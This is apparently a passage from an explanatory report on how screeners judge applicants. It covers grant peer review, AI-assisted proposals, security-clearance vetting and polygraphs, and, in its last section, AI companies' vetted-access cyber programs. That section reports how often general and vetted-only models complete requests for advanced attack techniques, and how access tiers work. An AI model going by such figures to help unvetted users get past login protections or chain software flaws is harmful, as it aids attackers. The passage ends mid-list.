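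Whether advice helps honest or dishonest applicants more depends on what an adviser can provide. Where officers rely on papers, prizes and memberships, an adviser can create evidence that a dishonest client never had, so dishonest clients gain more from each dollar spent. In an interview about an applicant's actual course and family, an adviser can mostly help an honest client give a fuller account. When visas are capped, as EB-1A visas are, some of the visas that advised applicants gain would otherwise have gone to honest people who applied without help.

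## What does a well-written proposal tell a reviewer?

Reviewers of research proposals have to judge work that nobody has done yet, so they rely on the applicant's record and the proposal itself. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, a few scientists read each proposal and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A panel then discusses the stronger ones. The success rate of new proposals for NIH's main type of grant fell from 25% in 1998 to 17% in 2024, according to *Grant writing coaching groups* (Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues, 2026). With so few proposals funded, a small difference in scores can decide who gets the money.

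Funders publish their criteria. Several in Norway, for example, ask reviewers to rate "excellence", "impact" and "implementation". Applicants know these words in advance, but they don't know what the scientist who reviews their proposal will count as excellent.

### The same proposal, different scores

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 proposals that NIH had already funded. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for different proposals. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer gave worse scores to proposals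 in which they had found more weaknesses, but reviewers disagreed about how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

That sounds worse than it is, because of how researchers measure agreement. The usual measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

reliability = V ÷ (V + N)

If V is the variance between proposals and N is the variance between reviewers who read the same one, the reliability of a single score is V/(V + N). When V is 1 and N is 2, reliability is one-third. The best proposals differ less from one another, so among them V might be only 0.1, and reliability would drop to about 0.05 even though N is still 2. All 25 proposals in the experiment had already won funding, so the result shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, but not that they can't tell good ones from bad ones.

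Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied the full range, using 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, because reviewers' errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

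The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, they would have needed 8 to 14.

The Norwegian data give funders little reason to expect that picking better reviewers would help. Reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers whom funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members.

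Reviewers can agree more without making better decisions. Averaging their scores cancels only the errors they don't share. If a confident opening page leads all of them to score a proposal slightly too high, adding another reviewer won't correct the error, and the shared bias will make their scores look more reliable.

### Words that go with winning

Scientists spend 66 of their 260 working days a year trying to get funding, according to Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*. To find out whether wording matters, they counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", appeared in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and in 3,210 proposals from one American university to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In a typical proposal,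 one word in every hundred is on the list.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation funded 16.8% of its proposals. One more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for factors such as the applicant's publications, past grants, age and gender. That would raise a typical proposal's estimated chance of funding from 14.8% to about 20%. For the NIH and NSF proposals, the same calculation gives odds about a third higher. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, which covers more than 11,000 biomedical proposals to two funders, puts the increase at over 50%.

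None of this proves that the promotional words helped proposals get funded. Some words on the list, such as "reproducible", "detailed" and "interdisciplinary", may be accurate descriptions, and a careful project gives its author more reason to use them. Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral ones, such as "unique" with "specific", and asked a language model to rate the tone. It rated most of the edited proposals as less positive, but removing positive words almost inevitably has that effect, and no human reviewer read the edited versions. A funder could test this more convincingly by sending reviewers the same proposal in both wordings.

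Even when applicants' names are hidden, reviewers can also reward a writing style that is more common in one gender. Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray studied proposals to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers did not see the applicants' names. Women were still 16% less likely than men to get a high score, as MIT Sloan reports. Men and women differed strongly in how often they used "broad" and "narrow" words, and the researchers suggest that this difference is a key reason for the gap.

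### Is good writing a sign of good science?

Reviewers may be right to reward good writing. Someone who has thought a project through can usually explain it, while a muddled plan is hard to describe clearly. A clear proposal would then be a signal in the sense of Spence's hiring model, because it would be easier for a good scientist to produce than for a poor one.

Peng and colleagues found some support for this. Proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation that used more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty. Those that were funded led to papers in more prestigious journals. The journals' average impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers get cited, was about 6.9 for proposals with one promotional word per hundred and 8.6 for those with two.

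But in the same data, novelty did not predict funding. If reviewers liked promotional words because they pointed to new ideas, you would expect proposals with newer ideas to do better. Journal prestige is also a doubtful test. Journal editors, like grant reviewers, read researchers' own accounts of why their work matters, so a talent for persuasion could help with both.

A stronger defence of review comes from what scientists produce after they are funded. The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* describes a study of more than 130,000 NIH proposals, in which better scores went with more publications, citations and patents. The study's annotated version, *Does peer review choose the best science?*, explains that it tested whether reviewers add anything to what an applicant's past accomplishments already show. Ferric Fang of the University of Washington and his coauthors then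 looked only at proposals with good scores. They report in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* that, within this group, the exact score poorly predicted what the scientists went on to produce.

The two findings are consistent for the same reason as the two studies of agreement. Reviewers can screen out weak proposals but can do little to rank the strong ones. A funder that can afford only one proposal in six has to choose among strong proposals that reviewers see as similar in substance, and I expect presentation to matter most in that choice.

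### What coaching does

Researchers could help separate skill at applying from scientific ability by coaching half of a group of similar scientists, then seeing who wins grants and who goes on to do good research. Nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment, but Okuyemi and colleagues came close. They gave all 367 early-career researchers they recruited five months of coaching, with eight online group sessions led by scientists who had won NIH grants.

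They then randomly assigned the groups to different kinds of extra support. Some researchers could get one-to-one help for another 18 months. Some had their scientific mentor review an early draft, join a group session and meet the coach. The table shows how many of the 271 faculty members won at least one national grant within 30 months.

| Coaching | Mentor not directly involved | Mentor directly involved |
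|---|---|---|
| Five months | 25% | 34% |
| Five months plus 18 months of access | 30% | 52% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that a mentor's involvement raised the odds of winning a grant by 87%. The effect of longer access was too uncertain to judge, and neither mentoring nor longer access helped postdoctoral fellows. Mentors didn't make people more likely to submit a proposal, so the gain came from submitted proposals doing better.

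The mentoring probably improved more than the writing. A mentor from the same field can also fix a badly designed experiment, which would improve the research itself. But the trial only counted awards, so it can't show whether the winners did better work.

The trial also can't show how much coaching helps compared with none. Faculty in the trial who applied for NIH's main research grant, or its equivalents, succeeded 43% of the time, against 17.6% nationally. But the researchers accepted only people who already had preliminary data, good facilities and time to write, and such people would probably have beaten the national average without coaching.

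### When a chatbot writes the proposal

Language models now offer much of the wording help a coach would give, at almost no cost. On the online job market Freelancer.com, how well a proposal was tailored to the job stopped predicting who would finish the work once such models spread. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the tailoring of each proposal and used click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models spread, proposals that took longer tended to be better tailored, but among those written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the ones that took longer tended to be less tailored.

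In their simulation of a market without written signals, wages fell by 5% and workers as a group ended up 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend time writing. Able workers lost most because they tended to charge more, and employers could no longer see what they would get for the extra money. Employers came out slightly ahead, by less than 1%, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. A research funder would not get that compensation, because grants do not get cheaper when weaker projects win them, so the whole loss would show up in the research.

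It is harder to say whether this has happened to grants, because funders rarely release the proposals they reject. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, avoided this problem by obtaining every proposal that two large American universities sent to NIH and NSF from 2021 to 2025. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and identified the words it used more often than the scientists had. They used this comparison to estimate how much of each later abstract a model had changed. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of AI, while a second cluster had AI changes in roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

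At NIH, proposals with heavy AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with light use. The comparison is between proposals by the same scientist, so the gap doesn't just reflect better scientists using more AI. But scientists may use AI more on the proposals they care about most. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no link between AI use and success. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, and the data come from two universities that may not represent the rest.

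Proposals with more AI use more closely resembled work that the same agency had recently funded. Among NSF awards, projects with heavy use ranked about five percentile points higher in similarity to that work than projects with light use. Rewriting old abstracts with a model did not make them more similar, so the resemblance seems to come from the ideas and not just the wording. Chatbots may steer scientists towards familiar topics, or scientists may use them more when writing up a safe project in a hurry.

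NIH grants whose proposals were written with heavy use of AI led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. This gives little reason to think that the AI-assisted proposals described better science.

Methods of measuring AI text are also going out of date. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases typical of AI in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After ChatGPT appeared, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. In 2026 it kept climbing at NIH but fell well below its peak at NSF and in Britain. Scientists may be using AI less where it fell, but it is at least as likely that newer models have dropped these words or that writers have learned to delete them. Naser warns that changes in the models, or in what writers know, can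 change the count even if AI use stays the same.

### Limiting applications instead of judging the writing

A funder that can't reliably recognize AI text will have trouble enforcing a ban on it. Qian and colleagues note that in July 2025 NIH said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. NSF instead holds scientists responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose their use of AI. Under NIH's rule, a scientist who admits to heavy use risks losing the application, while one who keeps quiet probably won't be caught. Like the Australian visa question about going home, the rule is hardest on candid people.

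NIH also limited each investigator to six applications a year. That is easier to enforce, since NIH only has to count names. It also makes sense because review is so noisy that repeated attempts improve an applicant's chances. If each application had an independent 10% chance, 20 applications would give an 88% chance of at least one grant, and six would give 47%. Hastily generated applications would do worse, but when drafting takes an afternoon instead of a month, even poor odds may be worth the trouble. The limit hurts honest scientists with more than six good ideas, but there are probably not many of them.

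The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are made public under their names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

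These rules test authors' understanding and put their reputations at risk, rather than judging their prose. Someone who understands a proof can explain it on camera with little preparation, while someone who doesn't will have to rehearse and may still look lost. Publishing the names means a careless paper can embarrass its author even if the conference rejects it. However, the rules also give up anonymous review, which protects unknown authors.

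Despite the rules, the public list had 1,665 submissions by November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous editions. There might have been even more without the limit, but a cap on each person does little if most people were submitting one or two papers before, because they can all double their output and stay within the rules. AI has also become good enough at theoretical computer science that many of the extra papers may be correct and worth having, but the committee still has to find reviewers for them.

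Another response is to stop ranking proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. Pier and her coauthors recommend removing the weaker proposals and choosing among the rest at random, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Some funders already do something similar. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022.

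A lottery removes the reward for polishing a proposal beyond what it needs to qualify. If the top 40% qualify and the funder can pay for half of them, the best-written proposal has the same 50% chance as one that barely qualified. But polish can still help a weak proposal qualify, and each extra application adds another chance of winning, as it did in the H-1B visa lottery. A funder that uses a lottery therefore has an even greater need for a limit on applications than one that doesn't.

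### Checking for foreign ties

American funders also screen applicants for undisclosed support from foreign governments. The agencies must have policies against improper foreign influence, such as recruitment programs that pay scientists to pass on their work, according to *Research Security* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The quality of the writing hardly matters here, because the screener is checking whether the applicant has disclosed all their jobs and funding.

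For years the Pentagon did little to vet the researchers it funded. It had two people to oversee more than 27,000 research awards, and about 80% of the Air Force transactions that inspectors sampled lacked documents that might have revealed a problem, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The Pentagon now plans to use automated vetting. The Transportation Department has started using AI to look for links between its grant applicants and potential adversaries, according to Graham's *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (2026).

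Computers are well suited to part of this job. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who campaigns for tighter research security, told C4ISRNET that AI should compare the organizations on disclosure forms with lists of banned ones, but that people must check the results because not every dangerous tie appears in machine-readable data. David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for security clearances, was more optimistic, but he too wanted human analysts to judge context and intent.

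A congressional committee that used AI to help trace Chinese links named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. Human investigators had made similar mistakes. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign from the first Trump administration, about 30% of the 77 cases concerned academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often they had not been required to disclose the ties, or the ties did not exist. Juries convicted one professor, Charles Lieber of Harvard, who had lied to investigators.

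Even an accurate system will raise many false alarms if real problems are rare. Five federal agencies checked more than 28,000 small-business proposals in 2024 and 2025 and flagged over 1,700 possible foreign risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). Suppose 1% of the proposals, or 280, had a real problem and the agencies caught them all. If each flag concerned a different proposal, more than four out of five flags would still have been wrong. How agencies treat the wrongly flagged applicants matters a great deal, and GAO has urged agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination.

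The Pentagon told C4ISRNET that its standard practice is not to give specifics about "the criteria and weighting" in its threat assessments. Under the published rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough on its own to deny someone a grant. But a researcher who doesn't know the weights may play it safe and drop a harmless collaboration that would have appeared in any search. Someone with a secret contract has less to change, because the payments were never in the publication record.

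## What do security clearance applicants hide, and what does vetting miss?

US security clearance investigators look into much more than the foreign ties that grant agencies have begun to check. A clearance lets its holder see classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carried out about 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to its then acting director, Overbaugh (2026), in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*.

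According to RAND, a research institute, the process starts when an agency or contractor makes a conditional job offer and, if the work requires it, sponsors the person for a clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as debts, drug use, foreign relatives and mental health. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then decides under 13 published guidelines. The adjudicator has to weigh the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, and whether someone could use it for blackmail. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, and lying on the form can be a crime.

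Applicants therefore know the standard but not everything investigators will look up or whom they will ask. Applicants refused a clearance learn more than those refused a visa, because they get a statement of reasons, as refused borrowers do, and can contest it. The Defense Department publishes individual hearing decisions on contractors' clearances, but not how many people win.

Refusals seem to be rare. In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, or 0.2%, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an analysis for a job site that serves people with clearances. But that caseload includes other kinds of decisions, and some agencies drop unsuitable people before the clearance stage. The CIA denied 8.5% of its applicants in 2015.

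### What applicants leave out

Some of the best figures on concealment come from a letter that the Defense Security Service, which then oversaw contractors' clearances, sent to Congress in 2017. It covers 486 contractor employees whom the government denied clearances that year. Of these, 165 had already received an interim clearance, which the agency grants after initial checks while the full investigation continues. In 151 of those cases, the applicant had left out a relevant problem and the initial checks had missed it.

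The letter mostly gives grounds other than lying, though Jones points out that people often misread the figures as showing that the 151 lost their clearances for lying. Of the 486 refusals, 378 cited the applicant's finances and 102 cited personal conduct, the category that includes false statements. These people got temporary access by hiding things and lost it when the investigators found what they had hidden. The figures don't show how many others hid something the investigators never found, because those people got their clearances.

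According to Overbaugh, the government plans to use interim Secret clearances more widely, with automated rules granting them to eligible applicants. That will let many honest people start work sooner. But an applicant who leaves out a debt has a simpler file than one who reports it, so rules that favour simple files could reward concealment unless the initial checks get better at finding debts.

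Conditional clearances do reward candour. DCSA can grant one to an applicant with a manageable problem under any of five guidelines, including those on drugs, alcohol and money. The personal conduct guideline, which covers lying to investigators, is not among the five. An applicant who admits to past drug use may therefore get a conditional clearance, while one caught lying about it has a second problem that a conditional clearance does not cover.

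### Avoiding treatment

Applicants can also avoid doing things they worry they would have to disclose. Some decline mental-health treatment because they fear losing or being denied a clearance, according to ClearanceJobs (2022). Most gaming leaves the quality being screened for unchanged, but avoiding treatment can worsen an applicant's mental health while their file shows no problem.

Official figures suggest that the fear is mostly mistaken. Jones reports the first of the table's three counts, DCSA reports the second, and DCSA's *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024) reports the third. Health.mil's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024) gives the period for the third.

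| Period | Clearance decisions | Involving psychological issues | Denied or revoked on psychological grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 2,361,717 | 46,985 | 12 |
| 2012–2020 | 5.4 million | 97,000 | 62 |
| 2013–2023 | 7,707,459 | 142,336 | 178 |

In the latest count, about one in 800 people with a psychological issue lost or failed to get a clearance for that reason alone. Another 1,165 lost or failed to get one but also had other problems. DCSA found no case based only on someone having sought care. More often, the problem was that people had not sought treatment they clearly needed, or had not followed it. Applicants who avoid care for fear of being denied a clearance can therefore make a denial more likely.

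The rate in the latest count is about five times the rate in the first. The agency may have changed how it counts, since adding two years to the first period more than doubled the number of decisions. But if the increase is real, the older figures were a little too reassuring.

The government has tried to remove applicants' reason for avoiding care. A 1995 executive order bars officials from holding counselling by itself against an applicant. DCSA's list of what applicants must report is also fairly narrow. It covers court-ordered and inpatient care, legal findings of incompetence, certain diagnoses, and problems that applicants think could affect their judgment. Ordinary counselling for grief or stress would usually fall outside it.

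These changes reduced what applicants have to disclose, but they did not end the fear that getting mental health care could jeopardize a clearance. Military Times (2023) found that the fear persisted among service members even though psychological conditions were only the seventh or eighth most common ground for refusing or revoking their clearances. DCSA still listed the fear as a reason for avoiding care in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a count of people who avoid treatment for this reason, so it is hard to tell whether the narrower questions have helped.

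The fear may persist partly because people hear about individual cases rather than denial rates. At the Energy Department's hearings office, which deals with about 140 contested clearances a year, psychological conditions made up 29 of the 202 concerns raised in fiscal 2023. Someone who followed only those hearings would think such conditions often caused problems for applicants. Applicants may also dread the process even when denial is unlikely, because investigators can ask for a summary of medical records or, in some cases, an independent psychological evaluation.

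### Dropping an automatic bar

Applicants have the strongest reason to hide something when admitting it would automatically disqualify them. In 2026 the FBI stopped automatically rejecting job applicants who had ever had sex with a prostitute, according to ABC News' *FBI no longer treating an applicant's experience with prostitution as automatic bar* (2026). It will still reject people who did so in the past ten years, three or more times, or while in a position of trust, and will consider the context of other cases. The FBI said that some otherwise suitable candidates, including service members, may have done this where it was legal, and that some applicants may themselves have been victims of sexual abuse.

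Suppose FBI investigators discover 40% of lies about such an encounter. Under the old rule, applicants who admitted one were always rejected, while those who lied had a 60% chance of getting past this point. If the FBI now accepts 70% of applicants who admit to one encounter long ago, honesty gives better odds than lying, even before counting the penalty for a false statement. If it accepts only 30%, some applicants will still be tempted to lie.

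Applicants can respond this way only if they know about the change. The details came from an unnamed person describing internal guidance, while the FBI stressed in its public statement that criminal sexual conduct still disqualifies people. An applicant who reads only the statement could reasonably conclude that silence is safer. The change also shifts the temptation to lie as well as reducing it, because the remaining limits give people a reason to misstate a date or a number.

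### Ten spies among 10,000

Some agencies also use polygraph tests, which record bodily responses such as changes in heart rate while someone answers questions. Examiners use these responses to infer whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and worked through an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. The example assumed a test more accurate than the research supports.

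If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the ten spies, it also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 flagged people is a spy. If it sets the test to raise few false alarms, it flags 39 loyal employees but catches only two spies. The second setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, fewer than the 99.9% the agency would get right by declaring everyone loyal.

This happens with any screen for something rare. The first setting flags 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees, a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds that an employee is a spy start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to about 5 to 999. The next table applies the same setting to groups with more spies.

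| Spies among 10,000 people | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 5% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,520 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

The test is equally good in every row. If there are ten spies and the test catches eight, half its flags will be correct only if it flags just eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, about one in 1,250. Because the loyal group is so large, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are spies.

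The research council also warned that well-resourced spies, whom agencies most want to catch, might learn to defeat the test. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, reports that Cuban intelligence gave two of its American agents practice polygraphs in 1985. Loyal employees don't get such training, and the council cites evidence that truthful people can show the responses examiners associate with deception if they belong to stigmatized groups or are already under suspicion.

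Even an inaccurate polygraph can be useful, because people who believe in it may confess or not apply. The council accepted this but warned that officials who also believe in the test may relax other precautions. It recommended that agencies use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for acting against an employee. Doctors often follow a rough test with a better one, but the council found no better test to follow the polygraph. The Energy Department, whose laboratories prompted the review, later cut its testing program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

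### When spies turn

A perfect initial screen would still miss people who decide to spy only after they are hired. According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), some people hide an intention to spy when they are hired, but more commonly people later find themselves in circumstances that make spying attractive.

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. At least 138 held a clearance when they began. Of the 62 known not to have held one, 21 worked with someone who had access to secrets, and ten relied on their memory of classified information. Just over half of the 67 people who began after 1989 were 40 or older at the time.

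Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, held a Top Secret clearance when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners, so he reported her under a masculine version of her name. An investigation at the start of his career could not have found a relationship that began decades later, and the reporting rule relied on him to identify her truthfully.

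But someone who was cleared before they started spying was not necessarily loyal when they got the clearance, and some spies sought access in order to spy. Walter Kendall Myers began working for Cuba in 1978, and a Cuban official told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department in 1985 and later obtained a Top Secret clearance. Ana Montes, one of the agents who took the practice polygraphs, became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. In both cases there was something for an investigator to find, and vetting missed it.

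The data include only known spies. If people who join intending to spy hide it better than those who start spying mid-career, the data will miss a larger share of them. The data also exclude would-be spies whom vetting deterred, so they cannot show how much the initial check achieves.

It is also unclear whether investigators look for the right things. Money problems are the main reason for refusals, but money was a motive for only 28% of the people who began spying after 1989, compared with 41% and 45% in the two earlier groups. Divided loyalties came second, at 22%. Money may be a less common motive now because agencies already refuse people deep in debt, which would mean the checks are working. But 68% of the recent group received no payment, so watching their bank accounts would have revealed little about most of them.

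### Watching people after they are cleared

For decades the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years to catch later changes. Continuous vetting replaces this with automatic record checks throughout a person's career. For example, the FBI can notify the agency when someone's criminal record changes, under a service DCSA calls Rap Back.

By January 2025, everyone in national security positions was in continuous vetting, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). The government is now adding other staff, and at the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. By then, continuous vetting covered 78% of the federal workforce and 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, which are sensitive but don't involve secrets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The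 council, which oversees the reform, rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

Continuous vetting has the same difficulty as the polygraph because offenders are rare. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and classed 92% as low risk and 2% as high risk. That is still about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months, and hardly any of them can concern spies. Most presumably concern ordinary trouble such as an arrest, which may be worth knowing about for other reasons. Reviews took 13 days on average. A manager at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs, so false alarms can do harm even when nobody loses a clearance.

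Agencies are automating parts of the vetting process. DCSA uses AI to make what one official called "little tiny decisions", which it then passes to a human, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. A separate system called eVetting decides simple cases automatically, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies use it. Faster processing should help with honest applicants who give up, since the Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified people have avoided government work because of the vetting. But it will not by itself uncover a fact that no record contains. Bishop's affair, for example, would have produced no arrest and perhaps no unusual payment. Continuous vetting checks other institutions' records on a person, whereas monitoring in AI access programs covers what people do with their access.

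### Lending out a clearance

A cleared person can also let someone else use the clearance. In October 2026 John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defense contractor with a Top Secret clearance, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that helped North Korea place remote workers in American companies. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Kurrle let others use his identity and clearance to apply for at least 88 jobs in 2025, many with government contractors. The applications led to nine offers, with salaries between $120,000 and $190,000. Kurrle says he didn't know about the North Korean connection at the time.

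Kurrle and his clearance were both real, so an employer who looked them up would have found nothing wrong. His accomplices did not need to forge proof of either, because he was cooperating with them. About one application in ten led to an offer, and each employer presumably saw only the application it received. Continuous vetting might not have detected the scheme either, since letting someone else use a name does not create a debt or a police record.

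A California company hired one of the accomplices as a software engineer for a generative AI project for the US military. It sent a laptop to Kurrle's home in Virginia, where he kept such laptops running for people abroad to use. On a video call to confirm the new employee's right to work, the company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It ended the job before the accomplice did any work on the military contract, but it had already paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of training. The longest job in the scheme lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800.

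The company caught the impostor by comparing the person with the credential. That check worked because the accomplice looked nothing like a 62-year-old American, and a better match or a convincing video filter might have passed. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, said researchers had already linked Kurrle to the scheme but until recently could not tell whether he was a participant or a victim of impersonation. Stronger account security can keep out a thief, but it does little when the account's owner is plugging in the laptop for someone else.

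## What do AI trusted-access programs ask of applicants?

AI companies began vetting some of their customers in 2026 because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. A company that can't tell them apart must either help attackers or turn away defenders, so vetting users lets it refuse fewer requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI holds that the risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model.

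OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted customers only, completed 95%. GPT-5.6-Cyber's predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The gap between the general-purpose model and the vetted-only version gives a rough idea of how much a place in the program would help an attacker.

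### From February to October

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership for organizations. It later announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. At about the same time, Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program to other applicants. They filled in a single form, the *Cyber Use Case*, meant for people who believed the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Everyone Anthropic approved got the same level of access.

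Both companies then divided their programs into tiers. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, and Anthropic announced three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so a security team that needs more than code review has a strong reason to apply. The rules have changed so quickly that advice from someone admitted in June was out of date by October.

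### OpenAI's Daybreak

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, live where OpenAI offers the program and pay for an eligible plan. They then turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text, and register a physical security key. OpenAI checks their identity only after these steps, so applicants buy the key before they know whether they qualify, and completing every step does not guarantee approval. Someone who later turns the setting off can lose access and have to verify again, and someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

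Besides identity, risk and intended use, OpenAI weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion goes beyond legitimacy, because an honest hobbyist with a well-protected account may still have little to contribute. OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures this ability or how much it matters.

It is also hard to see how intended use affects decisions about individual applicants, because OpenAI's published steps for them don't include describing their work, though the company reserves the right to ask. Organizations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the tasks they want help with and the account they will use. Signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee them a place.

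Blue changes less than applicants might expect. It removes the blocks that OpenAI's screening software places on some requests before the model can answer, but the model still refuses many requests itself. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% of the advanced requests, barely more than without it. That test covers attack techniques, which Blue is not meant for, so Blue may make a much larger difference for tasks such as analysing malware.

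Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. To get fewer refusals from those models, users need Daybreak Red, which has stronger verification. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but now only organizations can apply for Red, although some individuals may have it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialized model, requires another approval, and organizations that use it through OpenAI's API must register the IP addresses their requests come from.

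Refused individuals can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. If it doesn't, OpenAI's support staff can't change the result, as the security researcher at the Forbes Top 100 company found. OpenAI has said little about the fault that cut off some Blue users in August. It says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. That wording could describe a fault that let people in without a proper check or one that misjudged people who passed.

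### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Both individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It checks a photo ID, or an organization's registration details, and asks for a description of the security work. Organizations also attest to basic account security, which from December 15, 2026 will include phishing-resistant sign-in.

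Red Team Access covers authorized break-in tests and the writing of attack tools. Only organizations can apply, and an application can cover up to 75 people. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Applicants must attest to more controls than Defense Access applicants do, and Anthropic publishes lists of the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant.

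A firm that tests other companies' security needs one of four things in its own name:

- a listing as a body that assigns numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
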